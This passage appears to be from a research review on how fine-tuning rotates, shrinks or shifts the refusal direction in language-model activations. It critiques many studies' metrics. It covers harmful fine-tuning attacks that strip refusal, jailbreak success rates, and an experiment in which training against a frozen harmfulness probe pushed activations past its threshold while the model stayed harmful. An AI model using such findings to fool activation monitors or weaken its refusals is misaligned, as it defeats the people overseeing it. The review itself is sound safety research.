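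The cosine between those two selected directions reflects both rotation and a change of location. Comparing the models at the original location avoids this but may miss a refusal signal that now forms elsewhere. The apparent move could also be partly chance, because the team chose among the candidates with 32 validation prompts per class, so few that two candidates of nearly equal strength could easily swap ranks.

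The choice of token also affects what a direction represents. Given Zhao and colleagues' findings, a "harmfulness" probe that reads the last prompt token, as many do, may be tracking refusal instead. Harmfulness and refusal nearly always agree in the original model, so the mistake would go unnoticed until fine-tuning separated them.

A probe can sometimes separate harmful from harmless prompts by their vocabulary alone. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on only word counts, and it separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. A probe's near-perfect score on that pair of datasets is therefore no evidence that it detects more than vocabulary. A direction based on word cues could survive fine-tuning even if the model's representation of harmfulness disappeared, or rotate even if that representation stayed intact. For their own comparison, Lee and colleagues drew both classes from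 a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the word-count classifier scored 0.834 to 0.846. The frozen probes beat it in 67 of 72 cases.

Prompt sets that share vocabulary across the classes are even harder to classify. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier reached 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42% of prompts that only sounded harmful. Closely matched classes probably also lie closer together, which lowers $D$ and increases the sampling error in the cosine, so a closely matched prompt set needs more prompts.

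Mistakes in the data also affect the measurements. Many Alpaca instructions refer to an accompanying passage, but Varshney at first loaded them without the passages. The model gave answers like "I'm sorry, but you haven't provided any passage", which a text matcher counted as refusals. The apparent refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 37.5% to 5% once he corrected the prompts. The correction also lowered the measured separation between the classes in the early layers and raised it in the late ones.

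Studies of drift usually compare a change in activations with a change in refusal, but the measured change in refusal depends on how responses are scored. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts in two ways, by searching for explicit refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard 3 to classify each response as safe or unsafe. The methods disagreed on 9,653 responses, more than a tenth of the total. In 92% of the disagreements, the response contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Some of these responses restated the request and said it was illegal, which doesn't help an attacker. The refusal rate can therefore fall without a matching rise in the attack success rate, and a drift measure may correlate with one and not the other.

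Judges can also flag jailbreaks where none occurred. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks flagged 61 to 70% of the responses to plain benign prompts. Running matched benign prompts exposes both these false positives and models that refuse everything.

### Controls that a drift claim needs

- Use the same prompts, layer and token in both models, and scan other layers and tokens for a direction that has moved.
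- Report the number of prompts, the dimension and the distance between the class means, with a split-half cosine from inside each model.
- Compute $d'$ and AUROC on held-out prompts, along both the old direction and the re-estimated one.
- Report the class means and the accuracy at the old threshold, so that a shift is visible.
- Measure how far directions for unrelated labels rotate in the same models.
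- Match harmful and harmless prompts for topic and wording, and give the score of a text-only classifier on them.
- If using CKA, debias it and include a shuffled comparison.
- Score refusals and unsafe answers separately, include benign prompts, and check a sample by hand.

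## How the refusal direction rotates across training steps

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows how far the refusal direction rotated, but not when it rotated or whether refusal weakened at the same time. To find that out, researchers must save checkpoints during training and re-estimate the direction at each one. Only a few studies have done this, and they cover quite different kinds of training.

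### Ten epochs of benign fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 worked reasoning problems from UltraInteract and 10,000 general dialogue examples from Alpaca, with no intentionally harmful content. They trained for ten epochs using rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices. At successive checkpoints, they recomputed the difference in means at the last prompt token in every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction in that layer.

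The refusal direction rotated in all three models. It changed most sharply within the first epoch and continued to rotate throughout training, though comparatively little in the last five epochs. In both Llama models, the rotation tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers. The paper plots the cosines as curves and does not tabulate them, so it gives better evidence of when and where the direction rotated than of how far.

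Refusal weakened sharply over the same training. Across six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Those rates count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings also rose, from between 1.2 and 2.0 to between 3.3 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. The paper reports neither measure for the intermediate checkpoints, so it does not show whether refusal fell fastest when the direction rotated fastest.

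Du and colleagues attribute the early rotation to the training loss. At the start, the model predicts the new examples poorly, so the loss is high and the weight updates are large. As the loss falls, the updates shrink and the rotation slows. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition. One way to test it would be to lower the initial learning rate, which would shrink the early updates, and check whether the direction rotated less.

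Using the cosine does not explain the slowdown, because the cosine hardly responds to small angles. The first 10 degrees of rotation lower it by only 0.015, while going from 30 to 40 degrees lowers it by 0.10. A direction rotating at constant speed would therefore seem to start slowly and then accelerate, the opposite of what the team plotted. Estimation error is harder to rule out, because it can lower the cosine at the first checkpoint by an amount that doesn't grow afterwards. The paper's method description includes neither the number of prompts nor a split-half cosine.

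### Drift, distortion and interference under harmful fine-tuning

The cosine measures only where a single direction points. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) used a broader set of measures to work out what their training method should protect. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10 synthetic harmful examples and compared its activations with a refusal cone from the original model, the kind of multi-dimensional structure that Wollschläger and colleagues had described. Let $h$ be the activation on a harmful prompt, and let the columns of $B_0$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the original cone.

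The paper's first measure, directional drift, concerns how much of the activation lies in the original refusal subspace. It reports the projected length $\|B_0^{\top}h\|$ and an alignment score, defined as the cosine between $h$ and its projection. That cosine simplifies to

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|B_0^{\top}h\|}{\|h\|}$$

Geometric distortion concerns the subspace itself. The researchers estimated a new basis $B_t$ at each checkpoint and computed

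$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^{\top}B_t\|_*$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up the cosines of the principal angles, which are the angles between the best-matched directions of the two subspaces. The result is one minus the average cosine, so it is 0 if the subspace has not rotated.

The gradient of the training loss predicts how the next update will move an activation. The interference score is the length of the part of that movement inside the original refusal subspace, divided by the length of the whole movement.

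| Checkpoint | Alignment | Projected length (relative) | Subspace rotation | Interference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The last row matches the paper's layer-16 results for ReFT, a method that keeps the weights fixed and trains small edits to the activations. LoRA produced the same trends.

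A final subspace rotation of 0.31 means an average cosine of 0.69, or roughly 46 degrees. As in the benign runs, the subspace rotated fastest at the start, covering 0.13 of the 0.31 in the first fifth of training, and then slowed fairly gently.

Alignment and projected length provide nearly the same evidence. Alignment is the projected length divided by the activation's total length, and both measures fell to about 0.68 or 0.69 of their starting values, so the total length barely changed. The starting alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it means that 83% of the activation's squared length lies in a subspace with only a few of the model's 4,096 dimensions. That subspace probably captures features common to all prompts as well as refusal. Because the analysis follows only harmful prompts, it can't distinguish a weakening refusal signal from a shift in activations that harmless prompts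 share.

The interference score was 0.12 before training and reached 0.46. Both values are well above the roughly 0.03 expected if an update moved the activation in a random direction, which is the fraction of the movement's length that would lie in a four-dimensional subspace. Training therefore acted on the refusal subspace far more than chance would predict, but other subspaces with large activations might have shown the same effect, and the paper did not test this.

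Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also measured how evenly activations spread over the cone's four coordinates. The largest coordinate held 31% of the total on average before fine-tuning and 53% afterwards. The average entropy, which is 1.386 for an even spread, fell from 1.384 to 1.252. These numbers are inconsistent, because the average entropy cannot exceed about 1.21 if the largest of four shares averages 53%. At least one of the statistics must therefore differ from its stated definition. The activations may well have become more concentrated, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

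In *RefusalGuard*, subspace rotation was 0.21 at layer 8, peaked at 0.31 at layer 16 and fell to 0.22 at layer 24. In the benign runs, by contrast, Du and colleagues found that rotation in Llama models tended to increase with depth. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the training data, fine-tuning method and measure all differed, and *RefusalGuard* has no measurements from the last quarter of the network.

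The paper describes the geometric changes and the rise in attack success as tightly coupled, but this is weak evidence for a causal link. Across the six checkpoints, every quantity moves steadily in one direction, so each would correlate strongly with attack success, as would the number of training steps.

### Similar rotations, opposite behaviour

Changing the training objective is a better test of what rotation means, because it can change a model's behaviour while the task data stay the same. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA on three tasks in sequence: code generation, German-language summarisation and science questions. Some runs used only the task data, while others added 500 replay examples: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

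In supervised replay, the model learned to reproduce the written responses in the replay examples. In distillation, it learned to match the original model's scores for each possible next token in those responses. A fourth set of runs combined the two methods. After every task, the researchers re-estimated the refusal direction from 112 prompts per class, at a fixed layer and token. The table gives averages over three task orders, after the final task. Attack success is measured on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column gives the fraction of refusals that disappeared when the researchers ablated the model's own re-estimated direction.

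| Model | Training | Cosine with original | Length relative to original | Attack success rate | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 1.000 | 100% | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | Tasks only | 0.737 | 72% | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised replay | 0.718 | 84% | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | Distillation | 0.976 | 101% | 46.7% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 0.960 | 99% | 7.1% | 30% |
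| Llama 3 8B | None | 1.000 | 100% | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tasks only | 0.891 | 88% | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised replay | 0.827 | 91% | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Distillation | 0.995 | 101% | 4.9% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 0.992 | 100% | 1.4% | 54% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone rotated the direction by about 43 degrees, and supervised replay rotated it by about 44. The first model complied with 70% of harmful requests and the second with 1%. The size of a rotation therefore doesn't show whether a model has become more or less likely to refuse, or which way the direction moved. The paper reports each direction's cosine only with the original, and two directions that are each 43 degrees from the original could be identical or as much as 86 degrees apart.

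Distillation kept the direction almost fixed while the model learned the tasks about as well, so learning them did not require a large rotation. It also preserved the original model's faults. Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and 47% afterwards. Supervised replay made both models much safer by this measure but also more cautious. Mistral's refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding requests from OR-Bench rose from 13% to 66%.

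The ablation results show a change that the cosine misses. Llama refused nearly every harmful request after supervised replay, but ablating its new direction removed only 6% of those refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. The direction still came from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, but it no longer controlled most refusals. Another direction may have taken over, or refusal may have moved to a layer or token that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't examine. (The −29% for Mistral is a relative increase from a low base, since that model refused only 15% of the prompts before ablation.)

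How much a task weakens refusal evidently depends on the training that came before it, which also complicates the idea that the earliest training does the most damage. Llama's attack success rate rose only from 5.8% to 10.4% when it learned the science questions first, but finished at 47.7% on average when it learned them last.

Models that other developers have fine-tuned and released are just as hard to judge by rotation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares such models with their original chat models at one mid-depth layer. The cosine between the two models' directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among descendants of a 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.71 to 0.98 among those of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen. In a panel of 20 models, the cosine was only weakly associated with drops in score on a four-part evaluation. Two models, Sushi-Coder and Dyna-Guard, deteriorated noticeably even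 though their cosines were close to 1.

### Training that teaches refusal

Safety training rotates the direction too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach refusal to the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, which had not yet had chat training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. A reasoning variant uses example answers that begin by explaining why the request is safe or harmful. ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

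Supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and reasoning training all moved the refusal direction away from that of the pretrained model. In every model, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning training. The methods also affected the direction's length relative to the average activation length at each layer. In Qwen3, this relative length peaked between layers 22 and 30 after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning training.

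Models with similar refusal directions again behaved very differently. In Gemma, the directions of the supervised and ORPO models still had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in the late layers. But on the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark, attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the supervised model and never against the ORPO model.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the objective shapes the direction independently of the data, but their comparison does not fully separate the two. Supervised fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179. The supervised model also learned to begin its response with a refusal, while the reasoning model learned to begin with an explanation. If the team read the activations at the end of the prompt, as is usual, this alone could account for some of the difference between the models' directions.

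The effects of adversarial safety training are harder to track because the training prompts change along with the model. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied R2D2 in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. R2D2 keeps a pool of attacks, repeatedly strengthens them with an automated search, and trains the model to refuse them. They applied it to a pretrained Mistral 7B and compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue, using LoRA for 500 steps in both runs.

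At steps 50 and 100 of R2D2 training, a fixed set of attacks never succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless XSTest prompt. By step 500 it refused only 23% of those prompts, and the fixed attacks succeeded 25% of the time. New attacks designed for that checkpoint succeeded 61% of the time. The supervised model remained vulnerable throughout training, and 58% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it at the end.

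To measure rotation, the team collected the differences in means from many layers and token positions, found the three main directions among them, and computed principal angles relative to an early checkpoint. At step 500 the largest angle was 53 degrees for supervised fine-tuning and 43 degrees for R2D2. Lan and colleagues argue from this that more rotation does not mean more robust refusal. That fits the replay results, but two features of the measurement make the angles themselves hard to compare:

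- The reference checkpoint was step 5 for supervised fine-tuning and step 30 for R2D2, so the R2D2 figure leaves out more of the early training, when rotation may be fastest.
- One direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the collected vectors. The largest of the three angles may mostly reflect the other two directions, which carried very little.

The most effective direction also seemed to change layers. The team considered only directions whose removal barely affected the model's output on safe prompts and ranked them by how well they moved activations between the harmful and harmless groups. The best direction for R2D2 was at layer 23 or 24 through step 100 and at layer 0 by step 250. In the supervised run, it had moved to an early layer by step 50.

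At step 500, ablating the layer-0 direction in the R2D2 model increased refusals on XSTest from 23% to 36% and cut attack success from 25% to 0.3%, the opposite of what removing a refusal direction should do. The shift to layer 0 therefore should not be read as refusal itself moving there. A more cautious reading is that the selection rule stopped finding a usable refusal direction in the late layers, even though, according to the paper, late-layer directions could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

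### Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and larger models

Nearly all the step-by-step evidence comes from LoRA or ReFT. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) comes closest to providing such evidence for full fine-tuning. It trains all of a model's weights on four tasks, one of which uses harmful requests, and recomputes the activations at three layers after every 400 examples. But it takes the cosine between activations before and during training, which measures general change, and the activations could change a lot even if the refusal direction did not rotate.

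None of these studies follows the refusal direction through reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train chat and reasoning models. ORPO learns from a fixed set of preferences, and R2D2 trains towards fixed refusal text. Tsatsos found in preliminary work that reinforcement learning alone moved activations by less than 2% of their length, which suggests that the rotation might be small. However, Tsatsos studied finished models and did not isolate the refusal direction.

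Another gap is that none of these teams measured the direction in a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on their 10 harmful examples, and attacks then succeeded 70 to 76% of the time, so greater size did not protect refusal. But they published geometric measurements only for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

### Agreement and missing checks

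The studies agree that fine-tuning usually rotates the refusal direction, and that how far it rotates depends heavily on the training objective. In both the benign and the harmful runs with regular checkpoints, the direction rotated fastest near the start. In comparisons of different objectives or released models, the size of the rotation predicted behaviour poorly.

It is still unclear whether the refusal direction is especially vulnerable, because none of the studies ran Tsatsos's control, which compares the refusal direction's rotation with the rotation of directions for unrelated labels.

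Studies have paid little attention to sampling error. The comparison of supervised fine-tuning, reasoning and ORPO included a resampling test on its 256 pairs of prompts. Estimates of the same direction had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 in most layers but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early layers of Qwen3, so a modest difference between objectives in those layers could be noise. The replay study used the same 112 prompts per class at every checkpoint, which reduces the error. However, its harmful prompts came from OR-Bench and its harmless ones from XSTest, so its direction may partly reflect differences between the two datasets. It also computed AUROC on the same prompts it used to estimate the direction.

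The most important information missing from the cosine is the position of the two classes, which can shift or move closer together without changing it. The direction lengths in the replay study give some indication of how far apart the classes are, but not of how widely the prompts scatter or where either class sits relative to the original threshold.

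## How harmful and harmless prompts move closer together or shift

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) used an early measure of drift called embedding drift, which is how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations, regardless of direction. Later work compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, which can show whether the two classes moved closer together, spread out or shifted.

### Distance from the aligned model

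Huang, Hu and Liu took a pretrained Llama 2 7B and trained it to give safe answers to harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that mixed a sentiment-classification task with a varying share of harmful answers. They ran the safety-training examples through the model before and after this second stage and measured the Euclidean distance between the two sets of attention-layer outputs.

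The distance and the share of unsafe answers both grew with the share of harmful data. The model gave unsafe answers 48.6% of the time with no harmful data and 60.0% when a fifth of the examples were harmful. Because the two rose together, the team conjectured that the drift broke the safety training. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a later survey by the same group (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), calls drift a "plausible reason" and also suggests that harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more probable, including ones the model never saw in training.

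In the *Vaccine* results, more drift did not mean more harm when the starting models differed, which contradicts the simple version of the conjecture. A comparison model without the safety training drifted less than the safety-trained model, yet its share of unsafe answers rose from 34.2% to 79.2% over the same range of harmful data.

The distance in *Vaccine* also changed later than the rotation Du and colleagues measured, which was fastest in the first epoch. The distance began to climb at about step 1,000, the end of the fifth epoch (1,000 examples in batches of five), and the loss on the safety examples rose at about step 1,500. The two results don't conflict, because the training data and the measures were different, but the total distance and the angle of the refusal direction evidently need not change at the same time.

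The distance can't show whether harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together or shifted in the same direction, mainly because the safety-training examples all contain harmful questions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless prompts are centred on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1, and a monitor flags anything above 2 on the first axis. In each row below, the harmful prompts move by exactly 2.

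| Change | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | $d'$ on the first axis | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts approach | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 50% |
| Both classes shift towards the harmless side | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 50% |
| Both classes shift sideways | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | 98% |
| Harmful prompts move away | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | 6 | Nearly 100% |

If the harmful mean moves by $a$ and the harmless mean by $b$, their midpoint shifts by $(a+b)/2$ and the gap between them changes by $a-b$. Embedding drift depends on the size of $a$ and on how much individual harmful prompts' movements differ from $a$, but not on $b$.

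*Vaccine* also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. At high shares of harmful data, the points appeared to drift in one direction. That would fit a shift, but t-SNE doesn't preserve directions or distances, and the plot includes no harmless prompts.

### Weaker separation in a medical Llama

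Chhabra and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with a publicly released medical fine-tune to explain the results of SPECTRA, their method for restoring refusal. They used 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 200 harmless ones from Alpaca. At layer 13 and the last prompt token, the separation between the two sets, measured by $d'$, was lower in the medical model along all three directions: the original model's refusal direction, the medical model's own, and the one they scored on held-out prompts.

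A fall along the original direction alone could have resulted from rotation. The fall along the held-out direction is better evidence of a real loss, provided the team re-estimated that direction in each model, which they don't specify. The medical model's own refusal direction is less informative than it looks, because they extracted it at the fifth token from the end but scored it at the last token.

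Even a real loss of $d'$ could come from either shrinking or blurring, and the paper plots $d'$ without separating the two.

The team also measured how much layer 13 adds to the residual stream along each of the two refusal directions when the prompt is harmful. They call this quantity the write. It is the average of $r^{\top}Wx$, summed over the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, where $r$ is the refusal direction, $W$ is the matrix that produces a block's output, and $x$ is its input. The write fell by roughly a quarter along each direction.

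A smaller write could come from changed weights in $W$ or from changed inputs. With subscript 0 for the original model and 1 for the medical one, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$r^{\top}W_0x_0 - r^{\top}W_1x_1 = r^{\top}W_0(x_0 - x_1) + r^{\top}(W_0 - W_1)x_1$$

Chhabra and colleagues found that the last term, the effect of the changed weights, accounts for almost none of the loss. They conclude that the layer still works much as before but receives a weaker signal from the layers below it. They are probably right, but they tested only the output matrices. Layer 13 has other matrices that help compute $x$, such as those that determine which tokens attend to which, and any change in them would count as a changed input.

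This means the layer where a refusal direction works best may not be the layer that fine-tuning altered. The team averaged the write over harmful prompts only, so a drop of a quarter could be specific to harmful prompts or part of a shift that harmless prompts share.

The medical model still refused all 100 plain AdvBench requests, despite losing some separation between harmful and harmless prompts and a quarter of the write at one layer. Attacks that append an optimised string of characters succeeded 31% of the time, but the paper gives no matching figure for the original chat model, so it is unclear whether the weaker separation made the model more vulnerable.

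### The reported collapse of a guard model

The largest reported change is in guard models, which are classifiers that screen the inputs or outputs of another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples for three epochs. They used LoRA, with each model compressed to 4-bit precision, and compared activations at the last token of the final layer. The arrows in the table point from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

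| Guard model | Refusals | Distance between class means | Fisher score | CKA with original | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% → 0% | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The Fisher score is the distance between the class means divided by the sum of the two classes' average spreads. It resembles $d'$ but uses the spread over all coordinates instead of along one direction.

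Hossain and colleagues read the Granite result as a complete loss of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. They attribute the loss to specialisation, arguing that a guard model represents harm in only a few directions, which makes it efficient but brittle. As support, they cite a drift ratio of 77%, which they describe as the share of all activation change that falls within a "safety subspace".

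That subspace is less specific than its name suggests. The team built it by stacking each class's deviations from its own mean together with up to 32 enlarged copies of the difference between the means, then keeping the 32 strongest directions. One of those directions is roughly the difference in means, and the other 31 mostly capture variation within a class, such as topic and wording. There were only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones, repeated to make 40 of each, so the stacked data can span at most 57 directions, and the subspace includes more than half of them.

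The ratio is the average length of the movement inside the subspace divided by the average length of the whole movement. If the ratio were the same for every prompt, 0.77 would correspond to about 59% of the squared length, not 77% of the movement, because the lengths inside and outside the subspace don't add up to the whole length. A random movement in a model with 2,048 dimensions would give a ratio of about 0.13, so 0.77 is far above chance. But a high ratio doesn't show that fine-tuning targeted safety, because activations that depend on the prompt in any way tend to vary within the directions that separate these prompts.

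### Whether a CKA of zero is plausible

A CKA of 0.00 is a strange result for a model that has merely forgotten what harm is. Hossain and colleagues used only 64 prompts, which should make the upward bias of the standard estimate severe. An approximation given in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* simplifies, when both models have $d$ dimensions and the researcher uses $n$ prompts, to

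$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

for two sets of unrelated random numbers. With 2,048 dimensions and 64 prompts that is 0.97. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding random noise to activations, or mismatching the inputs, raised the standard score. Scrambling Granite's activations thoroughly could therefore have pushed its CKA up.

The bias is smaller for real activations, and the choice of CKA estimator could matter too. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular estimator can be arbitrarily small even for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample both the inputs and the neurons. But Hossain and colleagues could read every coordinate of the model, and the distance between the class means, which was also 0.00, does not depend on the CKA estimator.

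The zeros are easiest to explain together. If the fine-tuned model produced the same vector for every prompt, the class means would coincide, the Fisher score would be zero, and subtracting each column's mean would leave a matrix of zeros. CKA would then be zero divided by zero, which software commonly reports as 0 if it adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The paper's table also gives a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the original and fine-tuned models, which such software would return if the constant vector were itself all zeros.

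If every new activation is zero, each prompt's movement is its original activation with the sign reversed. The drift ratio of 0.77 would then measure how much of the original activations lay in the subspace, so it would also give no information about what fine-tuning targeted.

A numerical failure or a fault in reading the activations could produce this pattern, and both seem more likely than a precise erasure of harmfulness. The training was gentle, with fewer than 200 weight updates, and the same recipe left the other two guards with a CKA of 0.83. A plot of the same layer by Hossain and colleagues is evidence against exactly constant activations, because it gives the distance between the class centres as 20.39 before fine-tuning and 0.04 after, while the table gives 12.19 and 0.00. They don't explain the discrepancy, which might come from plotting a two-dimensional projection.

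The fall in refusals isn't enough to show a specific loss of safety. The test used only 20 harmful prompts, so the 85% refusal rate means 17 refusals, and the team counted refusals by searching for keywords. Granite Guardian also isn't meant to refuse requests. *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's paper on the model, says that users must run it in a scoring mode that answers "Yes" or "No" to a question about risk. After fine-tuning, none of the 20 outputs counted as either refusal or compliance, and the team describes such outputs as off-topic and incoherent. A model that had broken down in general would also produce outputs like these. Testing it on harmless questions would have helped to distinguish general breakdown from a specific loss of safety.

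The other two guards are more useful for understanding drift, because their numbers look like those of working models. In Llama Guard, the distance between the class means fell by 19%, while the combined spread (that distance divided by the Fisher score) rose by about 7%. The classes became less distinct, yet the keyword count of refusals went up. In WildGuard, the distance fell by 28% and the spread by 31%, so the classes stayed about as distinct on a smaller scale. Its refusals nevertheless dropped from seven of the 20 prompts to one. The CKA of 0.83 adds little in either case, since it is below the value random noise in 4,096 dimensions would give, and the paper has no shuffled comparison.

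### A shift produced by training against a probe

The clearest case of a shift comes from an experiment that used a harmfulness probe as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with two models that readily answer harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction ablated and an early Mistral 7B. The researchers fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA so that the probe would score the model's own answers as harmless, while penalising changes to its behaviour on ordinary instructions.

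For a token with probe score $z$, where a positive score means harmful, the training loss is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + z)$$

The loss is zero once the score is at or below −1. Above that, its gradient with respect to the activation is the probe's weight vector $w$, so every token scoring above −1 gets the same push in the direction $-w$. The loss has no term that rewards keeping harmful and harmless answers apart or improving the answers. A large enough shift of all activations by the same amount along $-w$ is sufficient to bring the loss to zero.

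When the researchers kept the probe frozen, the average scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell, and the harmful average crossed the probe's threshold of zero. In the Llama model, plots of the first five training steps show the activations shifting together to the harmless side, with the two classes still separable. The training loss went to zero, but the models remained harmful. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

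A new probe fitted to the altered models could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. These are the best values across all layers, so they show that the information survived somewhere in the model, but not necessarily at layer 19.

The new probes' high AUROC in these tests may also partly reflect vocabulary, as it can for probes applied to prompts. The new probes are applied to fixed answers from a dataset, in which harmful words are themselves a clue. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a dessert recipe, and a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

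In other runs, the researchers updated the probe after every training step, so a single shift could not keep the loss low for long. The probe's weight vector then rotated by up to about 90 degrees, and the models became less harmful. Explicit refusals still made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints. More often, the models reinterpreted the request, gave useless instructions or produced broken text. Newly fitted probes again had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, so the classes were about as separable as they were at the start, despite the rotation.

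Ordinary fine-tuning has no term that pushes activations along a probe's weight vector, so the frozen-probe result doesn't show that shifts of this size are common. It does show that a real model's activations can shift across a fixed threshold while the model remains harmful and the activations remain readable. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy at the old threshold fell much further than AUROC after harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that smaller or less tidy shifts also happen without a probe in the loss.

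### Features that persist but fire on different prompts

Means and spreads describe how the classes moved, but not which parts of the representation changed. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look at those parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx c + \sum_j z_j v_j$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, $v_j$ is the $j$-th vector in the dictionary, and $z_j$, which is zero for most $j$, is how strongly $v_j$ is active. The dictionary vectors are called features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Python code.

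In this view, the difference in means is approximately the sum of the feature vectors, each weighted by how much more active the feature is on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Fine-tuning can change those weights without changing the feature vectors. If the features that respond to harm all become proportionally less active, the classes move closer together and the direction of the difference stays the same. If a feature becomes more active on every prompt, both classes shift. If different features start responding to harm, the direction rotates.

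In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this kind of change in the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with 65,536 features of which 100 could be active at once, on six pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then applied the autoencoders unchanged to the corresponding chat models. The variance the autoencoders left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by only another 2 to 3% when the model changed as well.

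This could mean that the activations barely differed, so the team looked at the 13 to 17% of tokens where the cosine between the pretrained and chat activations was below 0.9. Even there, the old dictionary rebuilt the chat activation with an error of only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The sets of active features had changed considerably, with an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 means identical. Choosing the tokens with the largest differences makes a low overlap more likely, so this overlap doesn't describe the typical token.

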